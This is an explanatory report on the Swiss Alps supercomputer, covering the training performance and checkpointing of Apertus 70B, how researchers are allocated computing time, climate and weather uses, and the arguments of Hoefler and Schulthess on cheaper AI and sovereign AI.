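Training also slowed down when the GPUs exchanged many small pieces of data, because every collective operation has a fixed delay. A ring all-reduce among 128 GPUs takes 254 rounds. At about 5 microseconds per round, the delay comes to 1.3 milliseconds, which is longer than the time spent sending the gradients if they total less than about 16 MB. Megatron-LM, the training software, collects gradients in "buckets" before exchanging them, so the team made the buckets bigger to reduce the number of exchanges.

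A setting called vBoost also sped up training by shifting power from the memory to the GPU's cores within each module's 660-watt limit. This helped because training a language model depends more on calculation than on memory speed.

### How fast the training ran

With these changes, Apertus 70B reached its 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs, about a third of the advertised 16-bit peak.

The strong-scaling efficiency was about 80 per cent. A strong-scaling test keeps the work per step fixed while the number of GPUs grows, here from 32 to 4,096. On Alps, 128 times as many GPUs were about 102 times as fast, compared with 128 times under perfect scaling.

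Part of the loss comes from idle time in pipeline parallelism. If each copy of the model has eight stages and handles its 32 sequences one at a time, this idle time adds (8 − 1)/32, or 22 per cent, to the calculation time. On 32 GPUs, a single copy would handle all 4,096 sequences, so the idle time would add almost nothing.

Megatron-LM can shorten the wait by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one block. With five groups, the 22 per cent falls to about 4 per cent, but the GPUs must send more messages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the team used this method more to reach 4,096 GPUs. Coles and colleagues describe the change as going from two to five layers per group, which would mean fewer groups. But they also report more communication, so they may have meant going from two to five groups.

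At 723 tokens per second, 4,096 GPUs need about 59 days for 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}}{4{,}096\times723}\approx 5.1\text{ million seconds}.$$

That is 5.8 million GPU hours, close to the 6 million that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report for the main run. They call their figure an underestimate because it leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early phase. They estimate that repeating the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU hours. Their energy estimate of 5 gigawatt-hours matches 90 days at 560 watts per module.

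### Checkpoints

A job on 4,096 GPUs normally stops if one of them fails. The team therefore saved a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training state, every 250 steps and restarted from the latest one after a failure. Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work lost in each failure.

The Young–Daly formula finds the best compromise. If saving holds up the training for a time δ, failures occur every *M* on average, and the interval between checkpoints is *T*, the share of time lost is roughly

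$$\frac{\delta}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}.$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the lost work, because a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The sum is smallest when

$$T=\sqrt{2\delta M}.$$

Only the time during which training stops counts towards δ. On large systems this is typically a few seconds, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), even though the complete save takes minutes, because most of the writing happens in the background. The Apertus team also saved its checkpoints this way, and training slowed slightly during each save.

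Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they used the formula with a δ of "a few seconds" and an *M* of "a few hours". With 5 seconds per save and 4 hours between failures, the best interval is about 6 minutes. But 250 steps of 5.7 seconds last 24 minutes, four times as long. For 24 minutes to be the best interval with failures every 4 hours, each save would have to delay training by 70 seconds. The team may have counted the dip in speed, or wanted fewer of these huge files. The difference is small, since with 5 seconds and 4 hours the longer interval loses about 5 per cent of the time instead of just under 3.

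Other teams have also chosen long intervals. A training run on 504 GPUs, described in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), failed every 56 hours on average, and in two of its phases the team saved about a third as often as the formula recommends. If failures increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on 4,096 GPUs would fail about every 7 hours, which fits the "few hours" on Alps. For the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, the developers set the interval at 48 minutes after a similar calculation (*Every Activation Boosted*, 2025).

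Slurm limited each Apertus job to 48 hours. Each job saved a final checkpoint and ended a few minutes before the limit, and the next job, already in the queue, took over. CSCS also kept spare nodes ready to replace any that failed.

### Does Alps perform like a dedicated AI system?

Bianco and colleagues claim on a slide that the AI platform on Alps performs like a dedicated AI system with comparable hardware. The slide, which they credit to a webinar by Joost VandeVondele of CSCS, compares the Apertus run on 2,048 GH200 modules with Meta's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,856 H100 GPUs.

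The comparison is loose because Meta saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and CSCS every 250, and the slide gives no common measure of speed per GPU. It can support the claim that Apertus trained steadily once the faults were gone, which the measurements by Coles and colleagues confirm, but it cannot show that the GPUs on Alps did as much work as Meta's.

Lost time is a better test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days realistic for a run with 59 days of pure training, so training would take up 65 per cent of the time. The actual run may have done better. It used only 2,048 GPUs for the first 4.4 trillion tokens, so it would have needed 76 days at full speed. It took roughly three months, which puts the share at about 83 per cent, though the duration is too vague for an exact figure.

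AI research clusters have done somewhat better. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimates that runs of two days or more on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs spent about 90 per cent of their time on productive training, assuming well-chosen checkpoint intervals. IBM's engineers report in *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) that the company lost less than 10 per cent of its training time to failures, but its models had only 8 to 20 billion parameters. Some of the delays on Alps had external causes. A storm interrupted the cooling system, which uses water from Lake Lugano, and research for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for work on supercomputers, competed for time on the machine.

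The claim is therefore fair for the platform after the repairs, but it leaves out the work they required. The main campaign lasted about eight months and needed specialists from CSCS, HPE and NVIDIA. Not all of this work was needed because Alps is a general-purpose supercomputer. Alps was the first large machine with GH200 modules, and a dedicated AI system with the same chips would probably have had the same trouble with file caches and drivers. The storage interference, however, came from sharing the machine with other users.

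Coles and colleagues, including Hoefler, credit the repairs to teams, not individuals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues list Hoefler as one of the project's advisers. Their list of people who worked on the infrastructure includes Schuppli, VandeVondele and Schulthess, but not Hoefler.

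## Who uses Alps, and Hoefler's public case for AI computing

While Apertus was training, it shared Alps with weather forecasting, particle physics and many smaller AI projects. Researchers get time on the machine through a peer-reviewed competition, through an institution that pays for a share, or through the Swiss AI Initiative, which distributes its own block of GPU hours.

### Getting time on the machine

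CSCS's User Lab is open to academic researchers in every field. CSCS accepts proposals from postdoctoral researchers and above, and from foreign academic groups if they can prove that their programs use GPUs. Applicants first get a small preparatory allocation to measure how their code runs on Alps. CSCS then checks whether the project is technically feasible, outside scientists review it, and a panel recommends which projects to support.

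A large production project gets between 10,000 and 250,000 node hours a year. Larger requests go to an annual call, described in CSCS's *CHRONOS Tier 0 Projects*, in which three reviewers assess each proposal. The minimum request is equivalent to a million GPU hours, or about four days on all of Alps's Grace Hopper modules.

Most AI projects get access through the Swiss AI Initiative rather than the User Lab, because CSCS opens the Machine Learning Platform to User Lab applicants only if the initiative doesn't cover their proposal. The initiative began with over 10 million GPU hours from CSCS and 20 million francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes ETH Zurich, EPFL and PSI. It includes more than 800 researchers at over ten Swiss institutions. The initiative says it started in December 2023, while Bianco and colleagues say August 2023.

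The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* announces 10 to 20 million GPU hours for 2026. Small projects can apply at any time for up to 32,000 hours, while large ones request more than 500,000 in one of two annual calls. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*, 8.5 million hours were awarded in the third large call. The fourth closed in September 2026, and its preferred topics included AI safety, health and robotics. The initiative advertises these calls to researchers in Europe and beyond, but the main applicant for a large project must work at a Swiss public research institution, so foreign groups need a Swiss partner.

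The Grace Hopper part of Alps can supply about 94 million GPU hours a year (10,752 modules × 8,760 hours), so the hours offered for 2026 are between 11 and 21 per cent of that total.

### Weather, physics and the European partners

PSI helped to pay for a CSCS supercomputer as early as 2005 and has kept buying a share of the centre's main machines. It reserves this share mainly for projects that don't suit the User Lab. In August 2025, PSI's research facilities and particle accelerators began to rely on a remote computing setup for the first time, according to CSCS's *Computer Science HPC*. This was one of the two uses CSCS had specified Alps for.

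CSCS's *User Lab Projects* includes a particle physics project led by Constantia Alexandrou in Cyprus. Her group uses lattice QCD, which calculates the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time, to study a short-lived relative of the proton. A group at EPFL simulates the hot plasma in fusion reactors. Schulthess also names astrophysicists among the researchers who have run simulations at CSCS for decades.

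MeteoSwiss, the national weather service, computes its forecasts on its own part of Alps and has begun to add machine learning. It first used ICON, a conventional weather model, to reconstruct past weather over Switzerland at a resolution of 1 kilometre and 10 minutes. The reconstruction covers the same area as its new machine learning model. In *Sovereign AI and Data*, a talk from April 2026, Schulthess put the new model 24 hours ahead of pure simulation in forecasting skill, so its three-day forecast should be about as good as a simulated two-day one. The simulations remain necessary because they produced the detailed record of past weather.

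Schulthess also presented a data link with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). An "Alps data hypercube" in Bologna sits beside ECMWF's forecasting model and weather data archive, and connects them to Alps in Lugano. Hoefler told Lim that one set of kilometre-scale climate simulations can produce over an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Sending an exabyte over CSCS's outside connection, which runs at 400 gigabits per second, would take about 230 days, so it makes sense to store data of this size close to its source.

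### Hoefler's part in the 1.25-kilometre climate simulation

Global climate models usually divide the Earth into cells about 50 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a single rainstorm. In 2025 a European team simulated the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle together with cells 1.25 kilometres wide. Halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells and requires shorter time steps, so the computation grows about tenfold. Russo (2025) estimates that going from 50 kilometres to 1.25 takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation.

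Hoefler's group worked on the dynamical core, the part of ICON that solves the equations of atmospheric motion and takes up most of the computing time. Their software, DaCe, finds steps in existing code that don't depend on one another and rearranges them so that the GPUs can do more at once and move less data. Alexandru Calotoiu, a senior scientist in the group, did most of the work of applying it to ICON. In the team's tests, the automated method improved efficiency 20 per cent more than optimisation by hand.

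The climate scientists built the model configuration. *A Win for Climate Science* (Giuffreda, 2025) lists 26 team members, most at German institutions, and reports that they won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling with runs on Alps and on JUPITER in Germany. Hoefler was an important contributor but did not lead the whole project.

In April 2025 the model ran on 8,000 of Alps's Grace Hopper modules and simulated 82.5 days per day of computing. A second run in September reached 91.8. Hoefler concluded that a 30-year simulation was feasible because it would take less than four months. His estimate of the time is right, but if the faster run also used 8,000 modules, the simulation would use about 23 million GPU hours. That is more than the Swiss AI Initiative planned to give to all its projects in 2026, and Hoefler himself says that climate researchers need many simulations.

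### Full from the start

A new supercomputer normally fills up gradually and reaches full use around the middle of its life. Schulthess explained in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps was full almost immediately because of the general demand for AI, and the pre-training of Apertus in particular. It was still full in June 2026.

When Alps is full, giving GPU hours to one project means taking them from another. Schulthess has promoted the vClusters as a way to give AI priority when necessary, but they only reallocate existing nodes. Apertus at its largest used 4,096 modules, 38 per cent of the total. The climate run used 8,000 in April 2025, during the months when Apertus was training. That left 2,752 for everyone else, too few for Apertus to run at full size at the same time.

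MeteoSwiss needs its nodes at fixed times because a late weather forecast is useless, whereas a language model's training run can pause and resume from a checkpoint.

The application rules also show how scarce computing time is. Researchers renewing multi-year projects may ask for at most 20 per cent more than their original allocation, and nobody may resubmit a rejected proposal. CSCS directs programs that can't use GPUs mainly to LUMI in Finland, in which Switzerland has a share, and urges their developers to rewrite them. In November 2026 the centre wrote that scientific computing would probably have to adapt as AI increasingly shapes the design of supercomputers. AI therefore affects other sciences through the choice of hardware as well as through competition for computing time.

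### Apertus 1.5 and the inference service

On 24 July 2026, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 in the same two sizes as the first version. The new models accept images and sound as well as text, and are better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. The team had recently introduced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models for cheaper hardware.

CSCS (2026) names several users of the first version of Apertus. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Researchers at EPFL used it to build an open medical model, and the Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was meant to give organisations a trustworthy, transparent base for their own work, not to compete with the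 leading commercial models.

CSCS launched its inference service, which runs trained models, on the same day. Researchers can use it to send requests from their own programs to Apertus and other open models on CSCS hardware. The service is open to all CSCS users, and CSCS deducts the computing time from their existing project allocations. According to CSCS's *LLM Inference API Service*, the service does not record prompts or answers, and the data stay on infrastructure that the centre controls.

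When Hoefler joined CSCS in 2023, he aimed to make AI easy for scientists to use, and the service comes close to that aim. CSCS credits the service to a collaboration of researchers, AI experts and engineers, and does not name him.

### Hoefler's case for cheaper AI

In early 2024 Hoefler told Lim that CSCS was changing from a traditional supercomputing centre into a more AI-focused one, "inspired by leading data center providers". One reason he gave was that some AI weather models already matched the accuracy of conventional simulations at a thousandth of the cost, although they were still research projects.

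He gave a more political reason in March 2025, after winning the ACM Prize. He told Russo that the award validated the ambition of "not letting the United States and China be the only ones" to drive AI. In the same interview, he suggested that the biggest challenge might be accepting that AI methods can work even if we don't fully understand how they reach their results.

How far scientists should accept this depends on whether they can check the results independently. MeteoSwiss can compare a forecast with the weather a day later, thousands of times, and learn how far to trust a model it can't explain. Nobody can check a climate projection for 2060 that way, so Schulthess's 2023 demand for reproducible evidence of reliability applies especially to climate projections.

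In his technical talks, Hoefler makes a different argument, mainly about cost. He divides the recent history of AI into three eras in both *From Big Large Language Models to Fast Reasoning Language Models* (Paris, June 2025) and *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (Providence, September 2025).

In the first era, from 2017 to about 2022, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger. Large models were expensive to run for millions of customers, so in the second era developers trained smaller models on more and better text. This made each answer cheaper but required even more computing during training. In the third era, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, models use more computing on each question by working through it in steps.

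Hoefler uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, to explain the third era. In the design he presents, one language model proposes several possible next steps in an argument and a second one scores them. A search procedure extends the promising steps, sends the scores back up the tree of steps, and picks the best path. A single step can take thousands of runs of the model, which raises the price. In his price list, a million tokens cost $120 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 with GPT-4o at the end of 2024, but $60 with o1, and a single task with o3 could cost more than $5,000.

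His conclusion is that AI needs cheaper computing, and he claims that known methods can improve the ratio of cost to performance more than 1,000-fold. He gets about a factor of 10 from low-precision numbers, another 10 from sparse models, and 10 to 15 from cheaper network bandwidth. But the last factor applies only to the network, so multiplying all three overstates the saving. Suppose computation makes up 80 per cent of a system's cost and the network 20. If computation becomes 100 times cheaper and the network 10 times cheaper, the total falls from 100 to

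$$\frac{80}{100}+\frac{20}{10}=2.8,$$

which is a 36-fold saving. If compression also cuts the network traffic 100-fold, the saving rises to about 120-fold. That would still be enormous, but Apertus, as a dense model trained in 16 bits, achieved little of it.

In the Providence slides, Hoefler makes no case for a national AI platform. He mentions commercial clusters of over 100,000 GPUs and the Ultra Ethernet standard. His other talks have a similar emphasis. His keynote *Scalable and Efficient AI* (Hoefler, 2023), given before his appointment, was about efficiency. At the 2025 ISC conference, whose programme he chaired, he discussed low precision and sustainable computing, according to Scaling Intelligence's *Torsten Hoefler, ISC25 Program Chair, on Community, Connections, and the Vital Role* (2025).

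Two other items could mislead readers about his views. Swissnex, Switzerland's network for promoting its science abroad, announced a dialogue in Tokyo between Hoefler and his colleague John Lygeros about a "post-hyperscaler era", after the dominance of the largest cloud companies. The announcement also called Hoefler a central figure in Europe's push for sovereign computing, but these are Swissnex's words. The interview on efficient AI that CSCS published in September 2025 (Russo, 2025) was with Ana Klimovic, another ETH Zurich professor, who also recommended sparse models.

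### Regulation by computing power

Hoefler told Lim that AI regulation "absolutely must be a global effort" and compared it to arms control, which fails if some countries stay out. He added that AI is harder to regulate than weapons because most of its uses are good, and the same technology that helps design a treatment can help design a biological weapon.

He was commenting partly on the executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about a fifteenth of that number. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

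The order's short life partly supports Hoefler, since a rule that depends on one government can disappear with that government. But he overstated the case when he said that regulation by a few countries "just won't work". American companies were training many of the largest models, so an American rule alone could have covered much of its target. His argument does hold for developers in China, whom the rule could not have covered.

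### Schulthess on sovereignty, and how far Alps provides it

Schulthess makes the more developed case for a national platform. In his April 2026 talk, he divided sovereign AI into four dimensions: control of data centres, hardware and software; storage and use of data under applicable law; the ability to develop and train local models; and the authority to operate and govern the systems. According to Netzwoche's summary, his position is that a country can be digitally sovereign but not autonomous.

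Alps does well on three of the four. Swiss institutions trained Apertus in Switzerland and published how they did it, the inference service keeps researchers' data at CSCS, and CSCS decides who uses the machine.

Hardware is the weak point for Swiss independence, because the GPUs come from NVIDIA and the network from HPE, both American companies. CSCS owns the machine, so neither company can simply take it away, but Switzerland would need foreign suppliers again for repairs and for any successor. CSCS has more room for independence in software. Schulthess said that HPE's management system had proved inflexible and that CSCS had been working around its design flaws since 2020. The centre plans to replace it in 2027 with OpenCHAMI, an open-source system it is developing with partners including Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre and HPE itself.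 Open code reduces dependence on a single company, although much of the collaboration is American.

Size is a bigger obstacle to training new models. In September 2025 Schulthess warned that Alps would soon be too small for pre-training language models. The warning appears on a slide from the talk by Bianco and colleagues, which lists Hoefler as a co-author. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has more than nine times as many as Alps. Apertus took 6 million GPU hours to train, which such a cluster could complete in two and a half days at the same speed per GPU, if training scaled perfectly. Training a model at the compute threshold in Biden's order would occupy every Grace Hopper module on Alps for about eleven months.

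Alps has also slipped in the Top500, the Linpack ranking, from seventh in November 2024 to tenth in November 2026. Its performance stayed at about 434 petaflops while others built faster machines. The leader, China's Lineshine, reaches 2,198 petaflops. Alps has fallen further behind in AI than the loss of three places suggests. Inside IT's *Schweizer Supercomputer weiter in den Top 10* (2026) reports that the latest list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, and that the list's compilers attribute this to how much new hardware is going into AI data centres instead of supercomputers.

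These limits hurt Hoefler's ambition to help drive the field more than they hurt Schlag's aim of a model that public bodies can inspect and adapt. Ticino needs a good translator that it can run under its own control, which doesn't require the world's best model. According to the slide with Schulthess's warning, pre-training takes 99 per cent of the resources a model requires. If Hoefler is right that computing is moving from training to reasoning, that share should fall, and Alps could remain useful for adapting and running models after it becomes too small to pre-train them.

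Methods that need less computation would also help Alps do more with the GPUs it has. They would not close the gap with the commercial clusters, because companies with 100,000 GPUs can use the same methods.
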